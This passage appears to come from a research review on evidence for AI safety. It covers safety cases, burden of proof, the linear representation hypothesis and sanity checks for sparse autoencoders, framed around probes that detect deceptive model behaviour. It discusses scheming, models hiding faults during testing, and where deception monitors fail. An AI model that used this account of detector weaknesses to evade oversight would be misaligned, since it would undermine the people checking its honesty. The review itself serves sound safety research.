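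A developer could present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which they hold. By default, the system counts as unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of following fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they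 do.

Specialists in traditional safety engineering have criticised AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers typically start arguing for safety once a model is finished, then call it safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft makers also run tests, but their case for safety rests mainly on the decisions engineers made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms what the company wanted to do anyway. If they are right, the developer formally bears the burden of proof, but in practice the model once again counts as safe until somebody finds a danger.

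It's not clear how far developers can follow the example of aviation. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. A model's owner may also change it without telling the companies that build products on it. Developers can document careful training choices, but these do not determine what a model will do the way a blueprint determines a wing's shape. This makes evidence about internals more valuable, and harder to replace if a critic undermines it.

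### Drug approval and the fear of a ban

Supporters of this view often compare AI models to medicines. A company must show the U.S. Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can keep the drug off the market without proving that it is harmful. In many current arrangements for testing AI, outside evaluators look for dangers, and people assume that a model is safe if the evaluators find none. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts this with aviation, where the rule is to assume that a system is not valid until someone demonstrates that it is, and recommends the same rule for high-stakes AI.

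The usual objection is that nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like, so a law requiring one would in effect ban AI development. This is a good objection to literal proof, which the threshold formula doesn't support either. A developer would have to reduce the probability of danger to zero only if F / (F + M) were zero, which with a finite M would mean that false alarms did no harm. But a very low limit above zero could also amount to a ban. If a failure has the same small chance of occurring in every test, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that this chance is below 1 in 100,000. Those tests would cover only situations that someone had thought to include.

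Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims should meet stricter standards of evidence when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose AI system is safe, but compares such tests to clinical trials, which make claims about medicines more reliable even though they can't cover every kind of patient. On this reading, developers have to supply evidence that others can check, and a regulator decides whether it is enough.

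The comparison with medicines also shows that false alarms can do serious harm. When a regulator rejects a good drug, patients who needed it may die. Critics have accused the FDA of being too slow with COVID-19 vaccines and too lenient with a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Some people who favour strict rules for AI therefore prefer to compare it with aviation, where too much caution mostly costs money. AI may be closer to medicine, because holding back a safe model could delay useful research and let a less careful developer overtake a careful one.

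In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). The outline of the proposed SAFE AI Act relies instead on safety frameworks, outside checks and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

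### Disputed costs

The formula is only as reliable as the costs people put into it. Suppose two experts agree that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. One thinks a missed danger would cost nine times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 10%, and would release the model. The other thinks it would cost 999 times as much, which gives a threshold of 0.1%, and would withhold it. Further research on the model's activations could settle their dispute only if it moved the probability above 10% or below 0.1%.

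The harm an error would cause can be hard to estimate, as a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, according to DeepMind, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and found that it never defined "severe harm" or explained whether its evidence was rigorous enough for the harm at stake. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search, and a mistake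 could do very different amounts of harm in the two cases.

The reviewers had to define a severe incident themselves, as one that caused losses above $1 billion, between 100 and 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They then challenged the premise about stealth with two accidents that involved none. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample, though it involved no scheming. The Knight Capital losses were less than half of the reviewers' own minimum, which shows that even careful critics can lose track of which harms they are discussing.

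The consequences of an error also depend on how a model is used. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that the same safety case covers only use inside Google. A customer who buys access to the model does not get Google's internal oversight and has to make a new argument. This is Jeffrey's problem of the doctor and the vet, except that here the evidence itself may not apply to the second user.

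### Too many alarms

A low threshold produces many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs of an AI agent are deceptive, and that a probe catches half of these and wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It will raise 50 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 2.4% of its alarms are correct. With a threshold of 1%, the developer should act on every alarm. But people who see 40 false alarms for every real one are likely to start ignoring them or switch the monitor off. The formula leaves this out because it treats each decision separately.

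A partial solution is to match the response to the strength of the alarm. Having someone read a transcript costs far less than withdrawing a model, so the two actions have different values of F and therefore different thresholds. A 2.4% chance of deception can easily justify reading the transcript without justifying a withdrawal. Claims of danger based on doubtful evidence are most useful when a cheap next step can check them. If the only possible response is to stop a release, the same evidence may do more harm than good.

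### Who decides what is at stake

As M grows, the threshold approaches zero. Jeffrey gives an example in which the possible gain is so large that it makes sense to act on a hypothesis with a probability of only 0.001. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes it rational to live as a believer. Someone who says that a model could cause human extinction can use the same reasoning to justify stopping it on almost any evidence. A developer can use it to justify going ahead, by saying that a delay would lead to deaths or hand the lead to a reckless competitor. Each can shift the burden of proof without learning anything new about the model.

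Some people would avoid estimating probabilities and choose the action with the least bad worst case, a rule known as minimax. In the case above, if M is larger than F, this means treating the model as dangerous whatever the evidence of safety. Jeffrey objected that the rule makes sense only if nature is out to harm us. The objection is weaker for AI because, as Navaie notes, a model might deliberately hide its faults during testing. That possibility is a reason to distrust good test results, but it does not justify ignoring every kind of evidence.

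Developers currently have most of the control over these judgments. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a developer typically chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own precautions are sufficient. Under the scheme in *Affirmative safety*, a regulator would choose the risks and set the thresholds. If it set the thresholds before anyone ran the tests, neither a developer nor a critic could adjust the stakes to suit the results, though the cost estimates could still be wrong. Google DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The outside reviewers replied that until society does so, the company must say which harms it means, because nobody can check a claim that a model won't cause severe harm without knowing what the claim covers.

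## Whether linearity can be refuted, and what follows for the burden

All four views require someone to produce evidence, which assumes that evidence could settle the dispute. It is not obvious that evidence could settle the premise critics attack most often, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. If no result could count against the hypothesis, it would be unreasonable to ask critics to refute it.

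Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the version most researchers rely on has this problem. They counted the papers on Google Scholar that use the term and found 16 up to the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. They also sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis, and few of those papers test it. They list 11 that report supporting examples and six that report counterexamples, but 38 that assume linearity to justify a linear tool such as a probe, a steering vector or an SAE. The sorting is rough, since the 38 include the paper by Sutter and colleagues, which is about what happens without the assumption. But the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

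### The strong, weak and causal forms

According to the survey, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguished the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are stored as directions, from the weak form, that some are. One feature stored another way would refute the strong form, but no number of such counterexamples can refute the weak form, which is true if there is one good example.

The weak form also doesn't help the deception team much, because the team needs deception in particular to be a direction. Lee and colleagues complain that when someone finds a feature that is not linear, a supporter can always reply that it "wasn't one of the *some* features", or can redefine the feature until something linear turns up. They also doubt that favourable examples can be combined into a stronger case. Two studies of "gender" may examine different things, such as the step from "king" to "queen"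 in one and biased assumptions about nurses in the other. A result for one model may not hold for the next, whereas the universe physicists study stays the same. Even the classic word arithmetic depended on the test, since one set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

Park and colleagues proposed the causal form, which starts from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It combines three claims: the differences between such pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three claims fit together under a suitable way of measuring angles, but only in a model's last layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. A team with a probe in a middle layer therefore can't cite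 the proof as support.

### A version that could turn out to be false

Lee and colleagues want to replace the general hypothesis with claims about one feature at a time. A researcher names a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset D, and chooses an error tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly at that location if there are weights W and a constant b for which

average over D of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

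Here h(x) is the activation for the input x, y(x) is the feature's true value, and the loss measures how far the probe's answer is from y(x). If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, the left-hand side is the probe's error rate. The claim that the model uses the representation is separate, and researchers have to test it with an intervention.

The deception team would replace its claim that deception is a direction with a more specific one, for example that a linear probe at the twentieth layer of its model separates honest from deceptive transcripts of a certain kind with an error rate of at most 5%. Anyone with the model and such transcripts could refute this if it were false.

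A claim can fit the formula and still be empty. An error rate means little without a comparison to guessing. The weights may also fit accidental patterns in a small dataset, so the test has to use new examples. If a team limits D to role-play, other kinds of deception can't refute its claim, but the claim also doesn't help anyone who needs to detect them.

### Othello and the choice of feature

The board game Othello is a good test case because researchers know the exact state of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small model trained to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. A nonlinear probe could read the board state from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against linearity.

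Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, re-examined the same model. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were right 62 to 75% of the time, depending on the layer, while always guessing each square's most common state was right 62% of the time. Nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. When the researchers relabelled black and white as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, linear probes reached 99% by the fourth layer.

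The labels mattered because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = +1, which means m and t are both +1 or both −1. Suppose a linear probe computes the score am + bt + c. The scores in the two black cases add up to 2c, and so do the scores in the two white cases. The probe therefore can't put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. So a model can store m and t as directions without having any direction for colour, even though m and t together determine colour.

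Changing the feature after the first one fails is just what Lee and colleagues object to. But the new labels led to a new prediction that could have failed. If the model uses "mine" and "yours", adding the "mine" direction for a square should make it choose moves as though the disc there had changed hands. Nanda and colleagues tried this in 1,000 test cases and compared the model's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Redefining a feature is fair when the new claim has to pass a test of its own, as it did here. (The board does not explain everything the model does. Late in the game, it often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board.)

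This case also shows critics that a linear probe may fail only because researchers chose the wrong feature. But a supporter of linearity could give this explanation after every failure, because nobody can try every possible feature. The explanation should not count in linearity's defense until the supporter names a better feature and tests it.

### Magnitudes

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a counterexample to linearity that choosing a different feature did not remove. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. These networks are an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running summary. The smallest ones stored the symbols at different scales, much as 325 encodes three digits as one point on a number line. To read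 the 2, you first have to subtract the 300, and no fixed direction picks out the 2 alone.

Csordás and colleagues swapped one symbol for another inside the network and checked whether it repeated the altered sequence. In networks whose summary had 48 or 64 numbers, swaps based on linear subspaces worked at most 1% of the time, whether the researchers treated single symbols or neighbouring pairs as the features. Swaps based on scale worked 83% and 87% of the time. In the largest networks, with 1,024 numbers, the linear swaps always worked. The same search for linear subspaces also succeeded in small networks with a different set-up, so its failure in the 48- and 64-number networks probably wasn't due to a weak search method.

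This refutes the strong form as a claim about neural networks in general, but leaves open whether large language models ever store features this way. Language models are far bigger than these networks but also have far more to store, so it isn't clear whether they resemble the networks that were short of space or the ones that had plenty.

### Circles and spirals

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, then day a sits near the point

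(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

and moving on two days means turning about 103 degrees. No single direction can do this job. Using only the first of the two numbers, for example, Tuesday and Sunday look the same.

Researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose activations represent the days of the week in a circle, questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In one experiment, they moved a day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 also represents the days in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. A model can evidently have such a structure without being able to use it for the task.

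Lee and colleagues count the circles as counterexamples to the strong form. Engels and colleagues more carefully call the circles linear in one sense, because each lies in a small linear subspace, here a plane, and nonlinear in another, because a plane has more than one dimension. A linear probe with two outputs can read both coordinates. The experiments refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the claim that every feature occupies a small linear subspace. People who accept all the results can therefore still disagree about whether the hypothesis was refuted.

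A plot of a circle is weaker evidence without an intervention on the model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress records of which words occur together in passages of text. The months formed a circle because January occurs more often with February than with August. Yet a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Each month had its own direction, and the directions together formed the circle. A critic who cites a circle as evidence against single directions therefore needs to show, as Engels and colleagues did, that the model computes with the circle.

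The survey also lists three language models that place numbers on a spiral when adding two-digit numbers. A spiral around a straight axis combines a position on a line with a position on a circle, so again it counts against linearity only if a feature must have just one dimension.

### Relations with no linear form

Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, looked for a linear map from the activation for a subject to the activation for a related object:

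h(object) = W h(subject) + b

In two language models, researchers found simple linear maps for relations such as country and capital, but not for company and chief executive. This counts against the claim that a simple linear map captures each relation a model has learned. It doesn't show how the model stores the other relations, and a different linear scheme might still capture them.

The pattern in these results may matter more than the failures. Linear maps tended to appear when the training data often mentioned the subject and object together. A hypothesis based on this pattern would specify in advance which relations should be linear. Supporters could then no longer dismiss a failure by saying that only some relations are linear, but nobody has an equivalent rule for deception.

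### Smith's argument against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith's own doubts do not depend on finding a feature with an unusual shape. The strong feature hypothesis adds to the strong form the claim that each direction stands for something a person can understand on its own. If both were true, a long enough list of features would describe everything a model computes, and developers could check the model's safety by reading the list.

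Smith's argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know how to do something without containing an explicit statement of how to do it. A chess player who pictures the board still needs a way to use that picture to choose a move. If that required a second picture, the player would need a way to use the second picture too, and so on without end. So some working parts must produce the right moves without consulting another picture.

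The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a very deep search through possible future moves favours it. Its reasons are then spread over the whole search, and no single internal state contains them. Similarly, animals behave as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though most have no representation of that goal. A language model might also pursue a goal or deceive people without a feature for doing so, and a complete list of its features would then not reveal the danger.

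The argument shows only that the strong feature hypothesis could be false of language models. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls a neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights. Smith also accepts that researchers have found many features that are directions. The argument is a problem mainly for anyone who treats a list of features as complete, because even a perfect method of finding directions could not rule out that something else in the model matters.

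### Storing a feature and reading it out

Even for one feature, "linear" can mean two things. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear storage, where the activation is a sum of scaled feature directions, from linear readout, where a linear probe can recover each feature's strength.

Suppose a model stores deception along (1, 0) and role-play along (1, 1). If their strengths are p and q, the activation is (p + q, q). A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the strength of deception exactly, since (p + q) − q = p. But a researcher who steers with those weights adds two units of deception and removes one unit of role-play, because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). A probe could therefore measure deception perfectly even though its weights would be misleading as a steering vector.

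Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. They base this on distinctions like the one between two uses of a vector in a study of refusal. The researchers added the vector to activations, where its length matters, and also removed its direction from activations, where its length does not. Both interventions worked, and the study reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but object that the two uses treat the vector as different mathematical objects.

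Garg and colleagues also calculated how many numbers an activation needs to store m features if at most k of them are active at once. Earlier work had shown that about k log(m/k) numbers are enough if the readout can use any method. Garg and colleagues proved that if the readout must be linear, about k² log m numbers are enough and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. These formulas leave out constant factors.

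The k² comes from interference. A probe's total error stays below ε if its overlap with each of the k active features is below ε/k. Random directions overlap this little if the activation has about (log m)/(ε/k)² = k² log m/ε² numbers. Doubling k roughly doubles the space required with unrestricted readout and roughly quadruples it with linear readout. Adding a constant and a function such as ReLU to the probe doesn't change this much.

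These results help both sides. Critics can't argue that linear storage and readout would leave room for too few features, because the number of features can still grow exponentially with the size of the activation. But if many features are active at once, a model might store a feature linearly even though no linear probe can read it reliably. In that case, a failed probe refutes linear readout but not linear storage. The proofs cover the worst combination of active features, and readout may be easier on ordinary text. They also don't show which method real models use.

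### Why some restriction is necessary

If researchers dropped linearity and allowed any kind of representation, as a critic might suggest, unrestricted translations could match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove this under five conditions, including that activations preserve all the information in the input, that a suitable activation can produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task. A sufficiently complicated translation can then work much like a lookup table. It maps the activation to the input, the input to the algorithm's answer, and that answer to an activation that makes the network give it. The perfect match comes from the translation and reveals nothing about how the network works.

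In the experiments, models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The two smallest models never learned to do this, yet nonlinear translations could still match them to an algorithm that does. A larger model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful translation matched it almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear translation's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues say that this might incline people to favour linearity, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

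Some restriction is therefore necessary for a match to mean anything, but it doesn't have to be linearity. The powerful translations failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that were not in the training examples, so requiring translations to work on new names would have ruled them out. Researchers could also limit how complicated a translation may be, or try it on an untrained network as a null control. Linearity is easy to state and test, which makes it a sensible first choice even though it will miss some features. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They would consider linear translations if there is reason to expect the feature to be linear, and otherwise weigh accuracy against complexity.

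A critic who wants the deception team to abandon linearity must propose another restriction on the probe. If the activations preserve the text of a transcript, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could learn to detect deception from that text, and its success would not show that the model had detected it.

### What each kind of claim requires

Anyone who claims that models represent all features as directions bears the whole burden of proof. The small recurrent networks are counterexamples to that claim for neural networks in general, and the circles are counterexamples for language models if a direction means a single dimension. A supporter may claim instead that features occupy small subspaces, but must then acknowledge the change and name a result that would refute the new claim. The weak form, that some features are directions, needs no further proof because examples such as the Othello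 board have established it, but it doesn't support a claim about an untested feature.

A team that claims a model represents a particular feature linearly, such as deception, bears the burden of proof for that feature. It has to state the model, location, dataset, tolerance and any other assumptions, and say whether it is claiming that the model stores the feature, that the feature can be read out, or that the model uses it. It then has to meet its own tolerance on fresh examples and do clearly better than guessing. Critics can't rebut the claim by citing the circular representation of weekdays, just as the team can't support it by citing the linear board representation in Othello models. Critics need evidence about deception in that model, or a reason to think that the tolerance is too loose or the dataset too narrow for the proposed use.

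A team that merely uses a linear method does not have to prove linearity to report what it observes. Lee and colleagues accept that these findings are still valid as observations, but say that the reason for choosing a linear method is weaker if nobody has tested the assumption of linearity. A team that presents its linear probe as the best available should therefore also try a nonlinear one. The survey cites a study in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

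The exception is a search that finds nothing. To conclude from it that the model is not deceptive, the team needs evidence that this model would represent deception linearly, where the team looked, in the situations that matter. The weak form of the linearity hypothesis doesn't provide that evidence, and pointing out that it is missing is a sufficient objection.

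## What good scores for sparse autoencoders prove

Even if a model stores its features as directions, a team that trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) still has to show that the SAE found those directions rather than others that reconstruct the activations about as well. Researchers have no list of the true features to check against, so they usually score how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how readable its dictionary entries are, how well one or a few entries work as probes, and how well changing entries edits the model's answers. SAEs often do well on all four. Whether that meets the burden of proof depends on how easily a dictionary could get the same scores without having found the model's features.

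### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them, scaled by random strengths. They then trained four common SAE designs with 3,200 dictionary entries each, about 20 of them active at a time, so the settings matched the truth. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

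explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction scores 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest dictionary direction was above 0.8.

In the simpler of two settings, all features were equally common. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active entries for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, found 3 of the 3,200.

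In the more realistic setting, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7 and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The frequencies help explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still score well. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so a dictionary can omit most of the rare ones with little effect on its score. This is a problem for anyone looking for deception, which is probably rare in the ordinary text on which researchers train SAEs.

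The experiment shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. It is weaker evidence about how many features SAEs miss in real models, because the artificial features had random directions and occurred independently. Korznikov and colleagues admit this but argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. They also tested the four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated. TopK again did best, but the results depended heavily on how many entries could be active. Raising that number from 20 to 100 increased the average similarity between true features and their closest matches from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK.

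The artificial space was also crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so 19 other active features of similar strength disturb the measurement of any one feature by about 0.44 times its own strength (√19 × 0.1). For 160 random features active at once in the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives about 0.26, so real SAEs may have an easier task. But crowding alone can't explain why the three designs failed in the simpler setting, since TopK solved the same problem almost perfectly.

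### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues used null controls for them. The reasoning is that a good score supports a claim only if that score would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose that 80% of entries that match a real feature pass a readability test, and that 75% of entries that match nothing also pass. If an entry had an even chance of being real before the test, passing raises that chance only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.75), or about 52%.

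They trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three versions whose training was restricted. In the frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions are random and never change. In the frozen encoder, the patterns that activate the entries are random, and training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the partly frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active entries.

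| Test | Fully trained | Partly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing with a single entry (accuracy) | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by saying that their random baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the other three come from the partly frozen decoder, though the main text gives the latter's readability as 0.88. No single baseline matched trained SAEs on all four measures, although a reader of the summary could easily think one did. The frozen decoder was far worse at reconstruction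 and editing, and the partly frozen decoder was worse at probing.

"Match" also overstates the statistical evidence. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used only three training runs, which may have been too few to detect a difference in the remaining cases.

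The editing test measures whether researchers can change one fact about a subject without changing another, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact with success at preserving the second, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At the later layer of Gemma, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and most of the frozen versions about 0.49, so these methods performed about equally but barely edited anything. At the layer in the table, the frozen decoder was only slightly better than doing nothing, while the partly frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE.

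### How much the partly frozen decoder can learn

The argument therefore depends heavily on the partly frozen decoder and how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting directions. They conclude that this version can hardly align with meaningful features, and that its good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions.

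The calculation shows that the dictionary almost certainly can't contain the exact direction of the feature. But a direction can come close enough to be useful. Let r be the random starting direction and t the direction of a feature, both of length 1. In a space this large, r and t are almost at right angles. Training can then move the entry to

v = 0.8r + 0.6t

This vector has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its cosine with t is 0.6. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine with t of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. The entry can therefore become nearly 30 times as sensitive to the feature as a typical random direction. Calling it random is misleading, even though Korznikov and colleagues wouldn't count it as a recovered feature, since they required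 a cosine of 0.8 in their artificial test.

Under a stricter limit, which required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting point, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. But this limit still lets a direction that starts orthogonal to a feature reach a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31, with it. The results therefore show that an SAE can score well without finding exact directions, but they don't show that it can score well without learning.

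The frozen decoder avoids this problem because its directions can't move. But its encoder is still free to learn, and the encoder decides when each entry is active, which is what probing and readability measure. The frozen encoder is therefore the right null control for those two tests. Its probing accuracy was 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so random activation patterns achieved about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. About 30% of the frozen encoder's entries had readability scores above 0.7. Training improves the scores on both tests, but readers who see only a trained SAE's score can't tell how little of it may be due to the learned patterns.

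Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs barely learn new directions either. After 5% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions had hardly moved. Liu partly answers this in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. In a small network trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the dictionaries of separately trained SAEs kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes and ended 2.44 times as similar as random dictionaries. Directions can evidently keep improving long after reconstruction levels off, so an SAE's directions early in training don't show what it will have learned by the end. But a reconstruction score can also level off while the dictionary is still close to random, which supports the case against relying on that score.

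Another null control replaces the model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often had readability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. This is a more serious problem for readability scores than the partly frozen decoder, because a random model has learned nothing that could explain the scores.

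The original summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes only that the usual tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and describes this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. The evidence supports the revised claim. In Pollock's terms, the random baselines undercut the argument from good scores but do not rebut the claim that a particular SAE found real features.

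### Testing the tests

If the tests can't separate trained dictionaries from partly random ones, the tests may be at fault. Chanin checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which Korznikov and colleagues also used. In one part of the audit, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. For the default test of probing with one entry, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the test is evidently still too noisy to show that two such SAEs are equally good.

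Chanin also used artificial data to check whether better dictionaries get better scores. One dictionary was perfect, made of the true directions and given the exact strength of every feature. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a test of whether researchers can remove a misleading association, such as one between being a doctor and being a man.

Probing did much better. Across the trained SAEs, its scores were generally higher when the dictionary matched the truth more closely. But when a probe could use 16 entries to detect a single true feature, it was over 99% accurate on nearly every SAE, even though the average similarity between dictionary entries and their true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can combine several imperfect entries into an excellent detector. A researcher who saw only the 99% might well have assumed that the individual entries were right.

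Chanin compared four variants of one design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 measures could be used to tell the variants apart with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Someone who trained each variant once could have reported an improvement that was due to the random seed. Chanin's analysis of trained SAEs used one language model, and the artificial data was again based on the assumption that activations are sums of directions. Even a test that passes the whole audit might therefore give misleading results on a real model that stores some features differently.

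### Different runs, different features

A more direct test of whether an SAE has found the model's own features is to train it again. If the dictionary reflects the model, a second SAE trained on the same data should find mostly the same entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the entries of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted an entry as shared if both methods gave it the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

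SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across runs. Smaller ones trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were readable. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, with a readability score of 0.865, and its closest match in another run responded to unrelated word fragments.

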